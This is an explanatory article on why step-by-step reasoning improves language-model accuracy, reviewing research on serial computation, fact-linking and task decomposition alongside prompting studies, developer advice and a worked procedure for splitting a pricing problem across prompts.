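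He and colleagues used a puzzle about an object that can be in any of 60 orientations. The model gets a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation. The order matters, so counting the rotations of each kind is not enough. Four-layer transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those steps with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

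Other transformers in the same study worked without steps, although their training included the correct orientation at every point in the list. A two-layer model kept track for about 8 rotations, a four-layer model for about 30 and an eight-layer model for about 110. The serial explanation predicts this, because adding layers lets a model track more rotations in a single pass but doesn't remove the limit.

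In another version of the puzzle, where the order of the moves made no difference, small transformers could solve lists of 128 moves without any steps. Totalling the account with 300 transactions is a similar task, because the order of the transactions does not affect the total. Limited depth therefore does not rule out a correct total in one pass, and something else must explain why large models in the tests by Sinha and colleagues could not total more than about six numbers without written reasoning.

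Training may be part of the reason. A fixed-depth method can solve a third version of the puzzle, but the small transformers did not find it, and without steps they got only a quarter of the answers right on the longest lists. He and colleagues also gave the puzzles in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without steps, no model scored above 3% on any version, even with only four moves. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% right on four rotations and 29% on eight when the order mattered. So steps helped on lists far shorter than those the small transformers could handle in a single pass.

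In the same puzzle, small transformers trained to write only some of the intermediate orientations did no better than guessing. Training may have failed to teach them the larger jumps between written orientations. The fixed number of layers does not fully explain the result, since a four-layer model could track about 30 rotations in one pass.

He and colleagues erased, cut short and scrambled the chains of open reasoning models on competition mathematics. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B got 33% of one set of problems right, and the correct answer had already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. The model was apparently working out its answers as it wrote, because cutting the chain would have lowered accuracy only slightly if it had already had the answers at the start. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the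 sentence containing the answer was still intact. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

### Linking facts that rarely appear together

Limited depth is a less convincing explanation for why models struggle to combine two facts. A question such as "What is the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set?" needs only two look-ups, and even a two-layer transformer can learn to follow eight rotations in one pass.

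Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that working in steps helps because training text usually deals with a few closely related things at a time. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia article about France names Paris as the capital but may not mention the city's climate, which is described in the article about Paris. A model trained on these articles has few examples that link France directly to an oceanic climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two connections that appeared often in its training data.

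The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose a model knows how A affects B and how B affects C, and that A affects C only through B. It can then calculate

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum covers every possible value of B. For example, suppose heavy rain floods a football pitch 90% of the time, and the club cancels the match 80% of the time when the pitch is flooded and 10% of the time when it is not. The chance of a cancellation after heavy rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model can work this out without ever having seen rain and cancellations mentioned together.

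To test the idea, Prystawski and colleagues created artificial worlds in which they could control what a model saw. Each world had 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and some variables directly influenced others. The researchers trained a small transformer on a million samples from each of ten worlds. Each sample gave the values of a group of variables close together in the network of influences. In each world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample.

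The trained models then estimated the probability of one variable in such a pair from the value of the other. They either answered at once, first generated values for a suitable series of intermediate variables that the researchers had chosen, or generated their own intermediate steps. Both kinds of steps made the estimates significantly more accurate, and the models' own steps worked about as well as the researchers'. Irrelevant steps did not help, so the benefit did not come just from writing more text.

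The advantage of working in steps depended on the training data. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, steps made no substantial difference. When the samples grouped variables that were not true neighbours, the models did not reliably learn the individual connections, so they lacked accurate ones to link together. Models trained on true neighbours produced steps that captured the whole connection between the two variables about 70% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on false neighbours.

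The models also didn't need steps for variables that had appeared together in training, because they could already estimate those probabilities almost perfectly. A model could learn the distant relationships directly if it saw all the variables, including the pairs withheld from the others, but it needed more than three times as much training to match a model that was trained on neighbours and worked in steps.

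When a model had no good way to work out an answer, it tended to ignore the evidence and estimate how common each value was overall. If chatbots do the same with facts, they would tend to answer a question about an obscure place with something typical of such places. A wrong answer of this kind is hard to spot because it is plausible.

Prystawski and colleagues used small models and very simple worlds, which they had selected for strong relationships between distant variables. They also averaged ten attempts for every estimate that used steps. Estimates from only a few attempts were poor because the intermediate values varied between attempts. In the football example, a model will put the chance of a cancellation at 80% if it writes "the pitch is flooded" and at 10% if it writes "the pitch is not flooded". Only the average over many attempts comes close to 73%. Averaging matters less for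 a question about the capital of France, where the intermediate step has one correct answer.

The GPT-2 experiment with invented people supports the same explanation, since there too success depended on which facts the training data had combined.

### Replacing one large choice with several small ones

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives the third explanation. It treats answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers, and writing steps as making a series of smaller choices that narrow down the possibilities.

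They begin with how the error of a trained model depends on the number of options. Suppose the model has D training examples, spread evenly over m options, and the inputs vary in d independent ways. More options make errors more likely for two reasons. Each option has fewer examples, so a new question tends to be further from the nearest example with the same answer. The options also lie closer together, so a small difference between two questions can change the correct answer. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d), so the upper limit on the error is proportional to

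m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d).

If the model chooses directly among N answers, the limit grows as N^(2/d). If it takes n steps with m₁, m₂, …, mₙ options, the chance of an error anywhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the limit grows as

m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d).

The numbers of options at each step multiply to give N, but their contributions to the error add. The table shows the totals for 4,096 possible answers when d is 4, so each step contributes the square root of its number of options. The totals are relative values, not percentages.

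| Steps | Options at each step | Relative limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17.0 |

Dividing the choice into four steps reduces the limit from 64 to 11.3, but dividing it into twelve raises the limit again. The limit is also lower when each step has the same number of options. Two steps with 64 options each give 16, compared with 25.5 for two steps with 512 and 8 options.

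To find the best size, suppose that every step has m options. Reaching N answers then takes ln(N) / ln(m) steps, and the total is smallest when

m* = e^(d/2).

For d = 4 this is e², or about 7.4 options per step. The best number of steps is (2/d) × ln(N), which comes to about 4.2 for 4,096 answers. The exact number matters little near this value, since three, four and six steps give almost the same result.

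Steps can also make things worse when there are few possible answers. With four answers and d = 4, choosing directly gives a limit of 2, while splitting the choice into two steps with two options each raises the limit to 2.8.

Nadgir and colleagues use a similar argument for models that think for longer than the problem requires. They model the extra thinking as a longer route with more paths to each answer, so each step narrows the possibilities less. Some extra length helps if each step originally had more than m* choices, but any extra length does harm if each step had fewer. Doubling the twelve two-way steps in the table to 24 would raise the limit from 17.0 to 28.5.

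The theory also predicts that more capable models need fewer steps, because they capture more of the ways questions differ. If d rises from 4 to 6, the best number of steps for 4,096 answers falls from about 4.2 to 2.8.

### Evidence for an optimal number of steps

Nadgir and colleagues first tested the formula for a single choice by training an image model to sort a standard set of photographs into different numbers of categories, m. When the categories were meaningful, the error rose roughly as m^0.31, which corresponds to a d of about 6.5. They describe that value as close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, although it lies below that range. The fit supports the general shape of the formula more than its exact exponent.

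They then trained small transformers to find a true-or-false value by following a path through a branching tree. Error was lowest when the tree had the same number of branches at every level. In another experiment, longer routes also led to the correct value. As the theory predicts, the extra steps reduced accuracy when each step had few options and raised it when each step had many.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two sets of mathematics problems with five prompts. The shortest asked only for the important steps, while the longest asked the model to explain each step, check it and then check it again. Errors were least common at intermediate lengths. But the prompts also asked for different kinds of work and contained different examples. The model may have done worse when told to check everything twice because it is bad at checking,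 and not simply because it wrote too much.

Nadgir and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DeepSeek-V3, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. No single length was best for all the problems, so they divided the problems into four groups by how much the model usually wrote. Three groups had their lowest error at an intermediate length, but the hardest group had no clear optimum. They chose the boundaries between the groups to get the clearest signal, which makes the pattern less convincing. They acknowledge that these experiments do not definitively prove that an optimal length exists.

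The theory also has a gap, because it compares upper limits on error rather than actual errors. Nadgir and colleagues treat the limit for a direct answer as if it were the error itself, but a journey that takes at most 64 minutes may still be quicker than one that takes at most 11. They also assume that the model can identify plausible next steps, so that the only risk is choosing the wrong one. That assumption is reasonable for routine algebra but not for a problem where the model cannot identify a plausible first step.

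Users cannot apply the formula directly, because a step in the theory is the choice of one token, whereas a line of working contains many. Neither m nor d is easy to measure for a real question, either. For users, the formula implies only that asking for ever more detail may eventually reduce accuracy.

### When steps will not help

Each explanation predicts a different set of cases in which written steps bring no benefit.

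If steps help by letting a model do more sequential work, they are unnecessary when a single pass is enough, as it often is for sorting messages by topic or finding a name in a text. Padding the output with filler tokens should not help on sequential tasks. He and colleagues explain that these tokens let a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so they can help only when the work doesn't have to be done in order. A few lines of summary will also be too little for a long sequential task, even if they look sensible.

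If steps help by linking familiar facts, they are unnecessary when the question and its answer often appear together in the training data, as with the capital of France. Steps also fail when the model never learned one of the facts. For example, if it never learned who directed a film, asking it to name the director before giving the director's birth year only makes it write down a guess.

If steps help by making choices smaller, they will do little for questions with only a few possible answers, and adding more steps will do little when each one is already an easy choice. Steps should also help less when one of them contains nearly all the difficulty. For example, asking a chatbot to "choose the best of these 500 suppliers, then format the answer" creates two steps, but the chatbot still has to choose among all 500 suppliers in the first.

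Steps also create new chances for error. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the benefit of steps, using the example of 7 × 26. A model that has practised only single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can solve it as 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The steps help because the last question, 140 + 42, resembles the model's training data more than 7 × 26 does. But a mistake along the way changes the last question. If the model writes 7 × 6 = 48, it will correctly add 140 and 48 and get the wrong answer.

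How quickly the total error grows depends on how later steps change earlier errors. Zhang and colleagues show that it can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially. Suppose each of ten steps adds an error of one unit. If every step halves the errors it receives, the total stays below 2. If every step passes them on unchanged, the total is 10, and if every step doubles them, it is 1,023. Without a limit on how errors spread, the total can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is nearly right on every individual question.

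### How the explanations fit together

The three explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different obstacles. A model may lack the depth to do a calculation in one pass, it may have the depth but no practice in connecting two particular facts, or it may have to pick from too many answers at once. Working in steps can help with all three. In the example of 7 × 26, the steps spread the work over several passes, replace an unfamiliar question with familiar ones, and leave fewer answers to choose from at each point.

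Some results fit one explanation much better than the others. The rotation puzzle supports the serial explanation, because transformers that answered without steps failed on long lists even though they were trained on the correct orientation after every rotation. The artificial worlds support the explanation based on training data, because whether the same kind of transformer benefited from steps depended on which variables it had seen together.

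The explanations conflict over how many steps a problem needs. The rotation puzzle has 60 possible answers however long the list is. With d = 4, the formula from Nadgir and colleagues therefore gives an optimum of (2/4) × ln(60), or about two steps, whether the list has 8 rotations or 128. Yet the small transformers that He and colleagues trained succeeded only when they wrote down every orientation. The formula fails here because it assumes that the model can recognise the plausible next steps, which the model cannot do after two steps on a list of 128 rotations. The number of possible answers is therefore a poor guide to how many steps are needed for tasks such as tracking an object or carrying out a procedure, where the number of operations matters more.

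*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) also considers whether every step follows the same rule. It analyses a simple model that learns rules by counting what happens in worked examples. If the same rule applies at all T steps, each example shows it T times, so the model needs roughly 1/T as many examples. This saving disappears if each step has its own rule, because an example then shows each rule only once.

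Steps can still help when the rules differ, because uncertainty builds up between the question and the final answer. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes, and the correct one occurs 80% of the time and the other 20%, a gap of 60 percentage points. After four steps, the gap between the correct and wrong final answers is only 0.6^4, or about 13 points. Under the counting rule, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so learning the final answer directly takes about 21 times as many examples as learning one step. Wang and colleagues confirmed in artificial tests that steps helped more when the rule stayed the same, and that the relative advantage of using steps grew with noise.

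A running balance and a tax calculation on 200 invoices both repeat one rule, so a short worked example can show a chatbot everything it needs to do. When a problem requires a currency conversion, then a legal rule and then a probability, each example covers less of the work, and the user may need to explain every stage separately.

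## Asking for step-by-step work in a single prompt

A user can influence how a chatbot works through a problem without splitting it into several prompts. The user can include a worked example, add a phrase such as "think step by step", ask for a plan first, or leave the method to the model. In 2022, one such phrase more than quadrupled one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems. Most current chatbots write out steps anyway, so these phrases now add little, but they still help when a model would otherwise answer immediately.

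### Four ways to ask

Suppose the question is: "A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pens, keeps 35 for the office and shares the rest equally among 7 classes. How many pens does each class get?" The school buys 168 pens and has 133 left to share, so each class gets 19.

| Prompt | What the user adds to the question |
|---|---|
| No instruction | Nothing |
| Step by step | "Think step by step." |
| Plan and solve | "First make a plan for solving this. Then carry out the plan one step at a time." |
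| Worked example | Before the question: "A baker fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 6. How many are left? 3 × 8 = 24 rolls. 24 − 6 = 18. The answer is 18." |

Researchers call a prompt with examples few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot, so "think step by step" is often called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

### Results from 2022 and 2023

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of each new question. Earlier prompts had shown a model several questions with only their answers, but the Google team's examples also included the intermediate steps. They tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Scores on problems that needed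 only one operation improved very little or got worse.

The method worked only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Models gained almost nothing when they wrote the reasoning after the answer, or when they wrote a row of dots in place of the steps.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues found that a model could produce useful steps without any examples (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022). They began its reply with "Let's think step by step", let it continue, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows their results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. MultiArith is a set of word problems that each take several operations.

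| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the steps, since eight examples without steps helped far less than one short phrase asking for them. But on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, adding the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

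The wording also affected accuracy. "Let's think" on its own gave 57.5% on MultiArith. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search to find a better phrase, and the best one, which asked the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer", reached 82.0%.

In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined a GPT-3 model's step-by-step answers to 100 GSM8K problems. The model got 46 wrong. It misunderstood the problem in 27 cases, left out a step in 12 and miscalculated in 7. To prevent missing steps, they designed the plan-and-solve prompt, which asks the model for a plan. A longer version also tells the model to list the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

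Across six sets of mathematics problems, text-davinci-003 averaged 70.4% with "Let's think step by step", 72.9% with the request for a plan and 76.7% with the longer version of that request. With eight worked examples in the prompt (four for one of the sets), it averaged 77.6%. On GSM8K alone, the longer version scored only about three points higher than "Let's think step by step", probably because a plan is little help when the model has misread the question. Taking the most common of ten answers helped much more, raising the longer version's GSM8K score from about 59% to about 74%.

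### The Wharton report

By 2025, telling a model to think step by step helped much less. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times under each of three conditions: telling the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, telling it to think step by step, and giving no instruction.

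The table compares the step-by-step prompt with the direct one. The last column shows the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times.

| Model | Reasoning model | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5% | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | Not significant |
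| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Between +4.4% and +11.7% | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4% (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1% | Not significant |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9% | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3% | −13.1% |

The average can rise while the last column falls because steps help a model with some hard questions but occasionally cause it to get easy ones wrong. Even rare errors have a large effect on the 25-out-of-25 measure. A model that gets a question right 98% of the time has only about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of getting it right 25 times in a row. The average is the better guide for someone who asks a question once, while the stricter measure matters more to a business that sends the same kind of question thousands of times and needs consistent answers.

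The step-by-step prompt also took longer. Models without built-in reasoning took 35% to 600% longer, or about 5 to 15 seconds more. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds more, and gained around 3% at best.

Even the larger gains in the table overstate what most users would get from the phrase, because the direct prompt prohibited steps that many models would have written anyway. Meincke and colleagues report in their abstract that asking for steps had little effect on models that already reasoned this way by default. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much demanding an immediate answer hurts performance. It also covers only one set of questions, and the models are now several generations old.

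### When worked examples get in the way

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (August 2026), Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues re-examined worked examples. They tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K: Mathstral-7B, which Mistral trained for mathematics, and two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some prompts contained between one and 16 human-written worked solutions chosen at random from the GSM8K training set, and others contained solutions the model itself had produced. The researchers compared these with the problem alone and with "Let's think step by step", averaging over ten runs.

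For the prompts with examples, the table gives the best result that each model achieved with any number of them.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples written by people | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own step-by-step examples | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

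Mathstral scored almost ten points lower with human-written examples than with the problem alone. Pushkin and colleagues argue that the examples distract the model, which has to imitate someone else's style and format while solving the problem. Their results support this, because Mathstral lost very little when the examples were its own. Qwen's loss is less certain. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with human-written examples, but the full results include 87.6%, only one point below its score with the problem alone.

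Part of the apparent effect of examples came from the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. When Qwen saw one example and a program searched its replies for a final answer in the example's format, it scored 3%, because 96.5% of the replies did not follow that format. The same solutions scored 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state its answer as a number. A user who copies answers into a spreadsheet can run into the same problem, and a clear instruction about format solves most of it.

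Pushkin and colleagues expect free-form answers to overtake "Let's think step by step" as models improve, but in their tests the phrase still helped all three models. They compared models with different training rather than successive versions of one model, so the trend in the title remains a conjecture. The examples were also random, so a user who writes one for the task might get a better result.

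### Why the phrase became redundant

The phrase helps only if it makes a model write steps that it would otherwise have left out. Suppose a model writes steps in a share q₀ of its replies when nobody asks for them, and in a share q₁ when the user does. If it is right with probability a when it writes steps and b when it does not, the gain from asking is

(q₁ − q₀) × (a − b).

A model might be right 80% of the time when it writes out steps and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If asking for steps raises the share of replies that include them from 10% to 100%, accuracy rises by 0.9 × 40, or 36 percentage points. If the model already writes steps 95% of the time, asking adds only 2 points, even though the steps help just as much when they appear. This calculation assumes that the request doesn't change the quality of the steps, which may not be true of a reasoning model that has to write a second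 explanation for the user.

In 2022, models often went straight to an answer. Developers have since trained them on many worked solutions, so they now tend to write steps without being asked when a question looks like a reasoning problem. Reasoning models almost always do this on difficult questions.

The results for the three small models fit this account. Mathstral and Qwen gained 2.3 points each from the phrase, while Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, gained 14.1. Pushkin and colleagues show Llama's reply to a problem about mixing two drinks, where the correct answer is 15 litres of water. The reply began with "16 liters", then reached the right figure, but continued with muddled calculations and ended by justifying its first answer. Mathstral worked through the quantities before answering and got the problem right.

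The minimum of about 100 billion parameters no longer applies either. Asking for steps considerably helped Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than a tenth of that size. Smaller models can now write useful steps, presumably because their training data contained so many.

### What the developers advise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all recommend simpler prompts for models that reason before they reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and other early reasoning models, calls "think step by step" unnecessary and warns that it can make results worse. OpenAI has since moved that page to a section for older products, but its newer *Using GPT-5.5* similarly recommends describing the result and what would count as success, then letting the model choose how to get there. The prompting advice in *Using GPT-6* no longer discusses "think step by step" and covers matters such as writing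 style and when the model should ask questions.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that a general request to think thoroughly often leads to better reasoning than the user's own plan. It recommends asking for steps only as a fallback when thinking is off. Some Claude models may decline to write out their reasoning, in which case the user has to rely on the built-in thinking. Google's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash suggests that people who used chain-of-thought prompts with older models try a simpler prompt and a medium or high thinking level instead. It warns that elaborate prompts designed for older models may cause newer ones to over-analyse.

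This advice is about how a model should reason, so a prompt can still state what the task requires. OpenAI makes an exception when the exact path matters, and Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness is important. The shopkeeper with 200 invoices may need the chatbot to subtract the discount before calculating the tax, because the law requires that order. The prompt should include that instruction however capable the model is. Adding "Think carefully about each invoice" is much less likely to make a difference.

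The companies differ more on worked examples. OpenAI suggests that users of reasoning models try without examples first, then add a few that match the instructions closely if the task is complex. Anthropic recommends examples more strongly and advises giving the problem, the method and the expected answer in each. Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* also recommends examples, but advises starting with general instructions and adding explicit steps only if the first attempt fails. The developers can test their models far more extensively than outsiders can, but none of these guides supports its advice with measurements, so readers cannot tell how large the effects are or which tasks they apply to.

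### When asking still helps

The phrase is still useful when a model has no built-in reasoning or has it turned off. Users may not know this. For example, a shop's help chatbot may run on a large company's model with settings that the shop's developer chose for speed. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can also turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, except at the highest effort levels. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite defaults to a "minimal" thinking level, which means no thinking for most questions. Gemini 4 models do not support that level, according to Google Cloud.

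These fast settings suit some tasks. OpenAI recommends running GPT-5.5 without reasoning only when speed is critical and the task is something like classifying messages or looking up information. Fast chatbots can struggle with problems that have several dependent steps. For these, it is usually better to switch to a thinking mode, since the developer has trained the model to reason that way. If no such mode is available, the user can ask the chatbot to show its working in the reply.

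The phrase can also help with small models that people run on their own computers. Meincke and colleagues conclude that it is still generally useful for older or smaller models that don't write steps by default, and Llama's 14-point gain is an example. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* likewise says that its models without built-in reasoning benefit from more explicit instructions on how to do a task.

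A required format can also prevent a model from working in steps. The instruction "Reply with only the number" does this, but so can the order of the columns in a table. Suppose the shopkeeper asks a fast chatbot for a table with the columns "invoice", "tax due" and "calculation". The model has to write the tax before doing the calculation. Putting "calculation" before "tax due" lets the model use its working. The order matters much less for a reasoning model, which can do the calculation before it starts the table.

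Steps in the reply let the reader check the answer, even when they don't make it more accurate. If the chatbot gives only the final figure for a running balance, the reader can't check it line by line. With a reasoning model, it is better to ask for specific results, such as the balance after every transaction, than for an account of its thinking.

### Choosing a prompt

A sensible rule is to start with the question alone, in a thinking mode if there is one, and to add an instruction only if it could fix a fault in the reply. The question should still include the goal, any unusual conditions and the required format. The small gains and longer waits that Meincke and colleagues measured for reasoning models support this rule, as does the developers' advice. Neither that report nor the study by Pushkin and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so for the newest models the rule is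 based mainly on the companies' advice.

If the chatbot immediately answers a problem with several steps, the user should remove any demand for a short reply and ask for the working before the answer. The evidence for this advice is the strongest because it comes from models of very different ages, from GPT-3 in 2022 to Llama 3.1. On questions that take only one step, asking for working has brought little benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy.

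If the reply leaves out part of the problem, asking for a plan first may help, and the user can check the plan for the missing part before reading the calculations. The measured gains from planning prompts come from a GPT-3 model, so they are weak evidence about current chatbots. If the user already knows which stages the answer must cover, listing them in the prompt is more direct.

A worked example helps most when the chatbot uses the wrong method or an inconsistent layout. The example should follow the same rule as the real task and present the result in the same format. Examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy, so it is worth comparing results with and without one on a few questions whose answers the user knows, each in a new chat. A small difference, such as 17 out of 20 correct with one prompt and 16 with the other, means little, and the user may as well keep the shorter prompt.

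## Splitting a problem across several prompts

A user who divides a problem into several prompts takes over the planning and can check each result before using it. The method suits problems whose parts each have a definite answer. Giving the facts of a problem one at a time over a conversation is a different practice, and it makes chatbots much less accurate.

### The procedure

A shop buys 240 kettles at €18.50 each. It pays 7% duty and €312 for freight, and 15 of the kettles arrive broken. What price would give the shop a 25% margin on revenue? A current chatbot will probably answer a question this short correctly in one reply, but the same procedure works for longer ones:

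1. Write down the whole problem in one place, with every figure and condition.
2. List the subproblems, and note which earlier results each one needs.
3. Fix the units and the meaning of any term that people use in more than one way.
4. Put each subproblem in a new chat, with everything the chatbot needs to answer it.
5. Pass on only the results that the next subproblem uses.
6. Assemble the final answer and compare it with the problem as first written.

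The kettle question divides into four subproblems.

| Subproblem | Needs | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Total cost of the delivery | Nothing | €4,440.00 + €310.80 duty + €312.00 freight | €5,062.80 |
| B. Number of kettles fit for sale | Nothing | 240 − 15 | 225 |
| C. Cost of each sellable kettle | A and B | €5,062.80 / 225 | €22.50 |
| D. Selling price | C | €22.50 / 0.75 | €30.00 |

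The user can ask A and B in either order, but has to ask both before C. A chatbot can draft a list like this, and the user should read it before going further, because a mistake in the list affects every later step.

The question leaves several terms undefined. The table applies duty only to the price of the goods. If duty also applies to the freight, it comes to €332.64 and the selling price rises to €30.13. The table also includes no supplier refund for broken kettles. A refund of €18.50 for each would lower the selling price to €28.36. The user should also decide whether the price includes sales tax (here it does not) and what "margin" means.

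Each prompt then has to make sense without the others. For D, the user might write: "A kettle costs a shop €22.50. At what selling price, before sales tax, is the profit 25% of the selling price?" The prompt leaves out freight, duty and breakages because the €22.50 already accounts for them. Starting a new chat also keeps any earlier mistakes out of the context, where they could lead to more.

Intermediate results should keep their decimals. The exact cost of a sellable kettle is €22.5013. Rounding it to €22.50 makes no difference to the price in cents, but rounding it to €23 would raise the price to €30.67.

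When assembling the answer, the user can check that all six figures in the original question (240, €18.50, 7%, €312, 15 and 25%) appear in the working. If the 15 is missing, the calculation has left out the broken kettles.

### A margin mistaken for a mark-up

A margin is profit as a share of the selling price, while a mark-up is profit as a share of the cost. For a cost c and a rate r, the price is c / (1 − r) with a margin and c × (1 + r) with a mark-up. A 25% mark-up on the kettles gives a price of €28.13 and a profit of €5.63 per kettle, which is 20% of the price. If the shop sells all 225, it takes in about €420 less than it would with a 25% margin.

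If a chatbot answers the whole question with "€28.13", nothing about the figure looks wrong. Even a reader who suspects a mistake can't tell which one it is, because two different mistakes give the same price. One is to treat the margin as a mark-up, which means dividing €5,062.80 by 225 and multiplying by 1.25. The other is to use the margin correctly but forget the broken kettles, which means dividing by 240 and then by 0.75. Both calculations are the same as dividing by 180.

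The user can tell from the separate results which mistake the chatbot made. If C gives €21.10, the chatbot has spread the cost over all 240 kettles. If C gives €22.50 and D gives €28.13, the mistake is in D. Because D has only one operation, the user can see that the chatbot multiplied by 1.25 instead of dividing by 0.75.

Splitting the problem does not by itself prevent the confusion. The instruction "add a 25% margin to €22.50" is as likely to lead to the wrong calculation in a separate prompt as in a long one. But writing D as a separate question gives the user a reason to spell out what the 25% refers to.

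### Origins in 2022

In 2022, researchers proposed several ways of dividing problems for language models. With the self-ask prompt, from Press and colleagues, the model generates the smaller questions itself. Decomposed prompting, from Khot and colleagues, gives each kind of subtask its own prompt. For example, one prompt might only split names into words, and another might only pick out letters.

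Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, the model receives examples of how to divide problems and lists the subproblems of a new one. In the second, it solves those subproblems in order, and each new prompt contains the earlier subproblems and their answers. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) takes the name from a teaching technique that uses a series of prompts to help a student learn a skill.

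One of their tasks was to join the last letters of the words in a list. The model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke". For "think, machine, learning", it starts from "ke" and only has to add the "g". In the chain-of-thought examples the researchers used for comparison, the model begins each list from scratch.

In SCAN, a harder test, the model must translate a command into the actions that carry it out, so "look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. The model divides a long command into shorter ones, works out the actions for each, and combines them. In the most difficult version of the test, the commands require longer series of actions than the commands in the training set do.

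The table shows the accuracy of code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. Each figure is an average over many problems.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer series of actions | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters of 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| Numerical questions about football passages | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
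| GSM8K, two steps | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

The SCAN result is the most favourable in the table. SCAN commands and lists of words are easy to divide because the wording or the order of the list shows where to cut. The method barely helped overall on school word problems, which have no such obvious division, and did slightly worse on the shortest ones. For GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues also used a single prompt to divide and solve each problem, so those figures measure the benefit of listing subproblems more than the benefit of separate prompts.

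Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed if a person broke them into the right steps. That suggests the model could carry out the steps but had trouble finding them. Examples of how to break down one kind of problem also did not transfer well to another. For instance, word problems did not teach the model how to break down a question such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, which requires finding out when he lived and when laptops appeared.

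Least-to-most prompts also get longer with each subproblem. If each of ten subproblems takes 100 tokens and every prompt repeats the earlier ones, the model reads 100 tokens, then 200, and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 5,500. Passing on only the necessary results keeps the prompts short.

### When dividing a problem pays

Dividing a problem creates two extra tasks, making the division and combining the results, and either can go wrong. Suppose the division is right with probability d, each of k subproblems with probability u, and the combination with probability m. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final answer is right with probability

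d × u^k × m.

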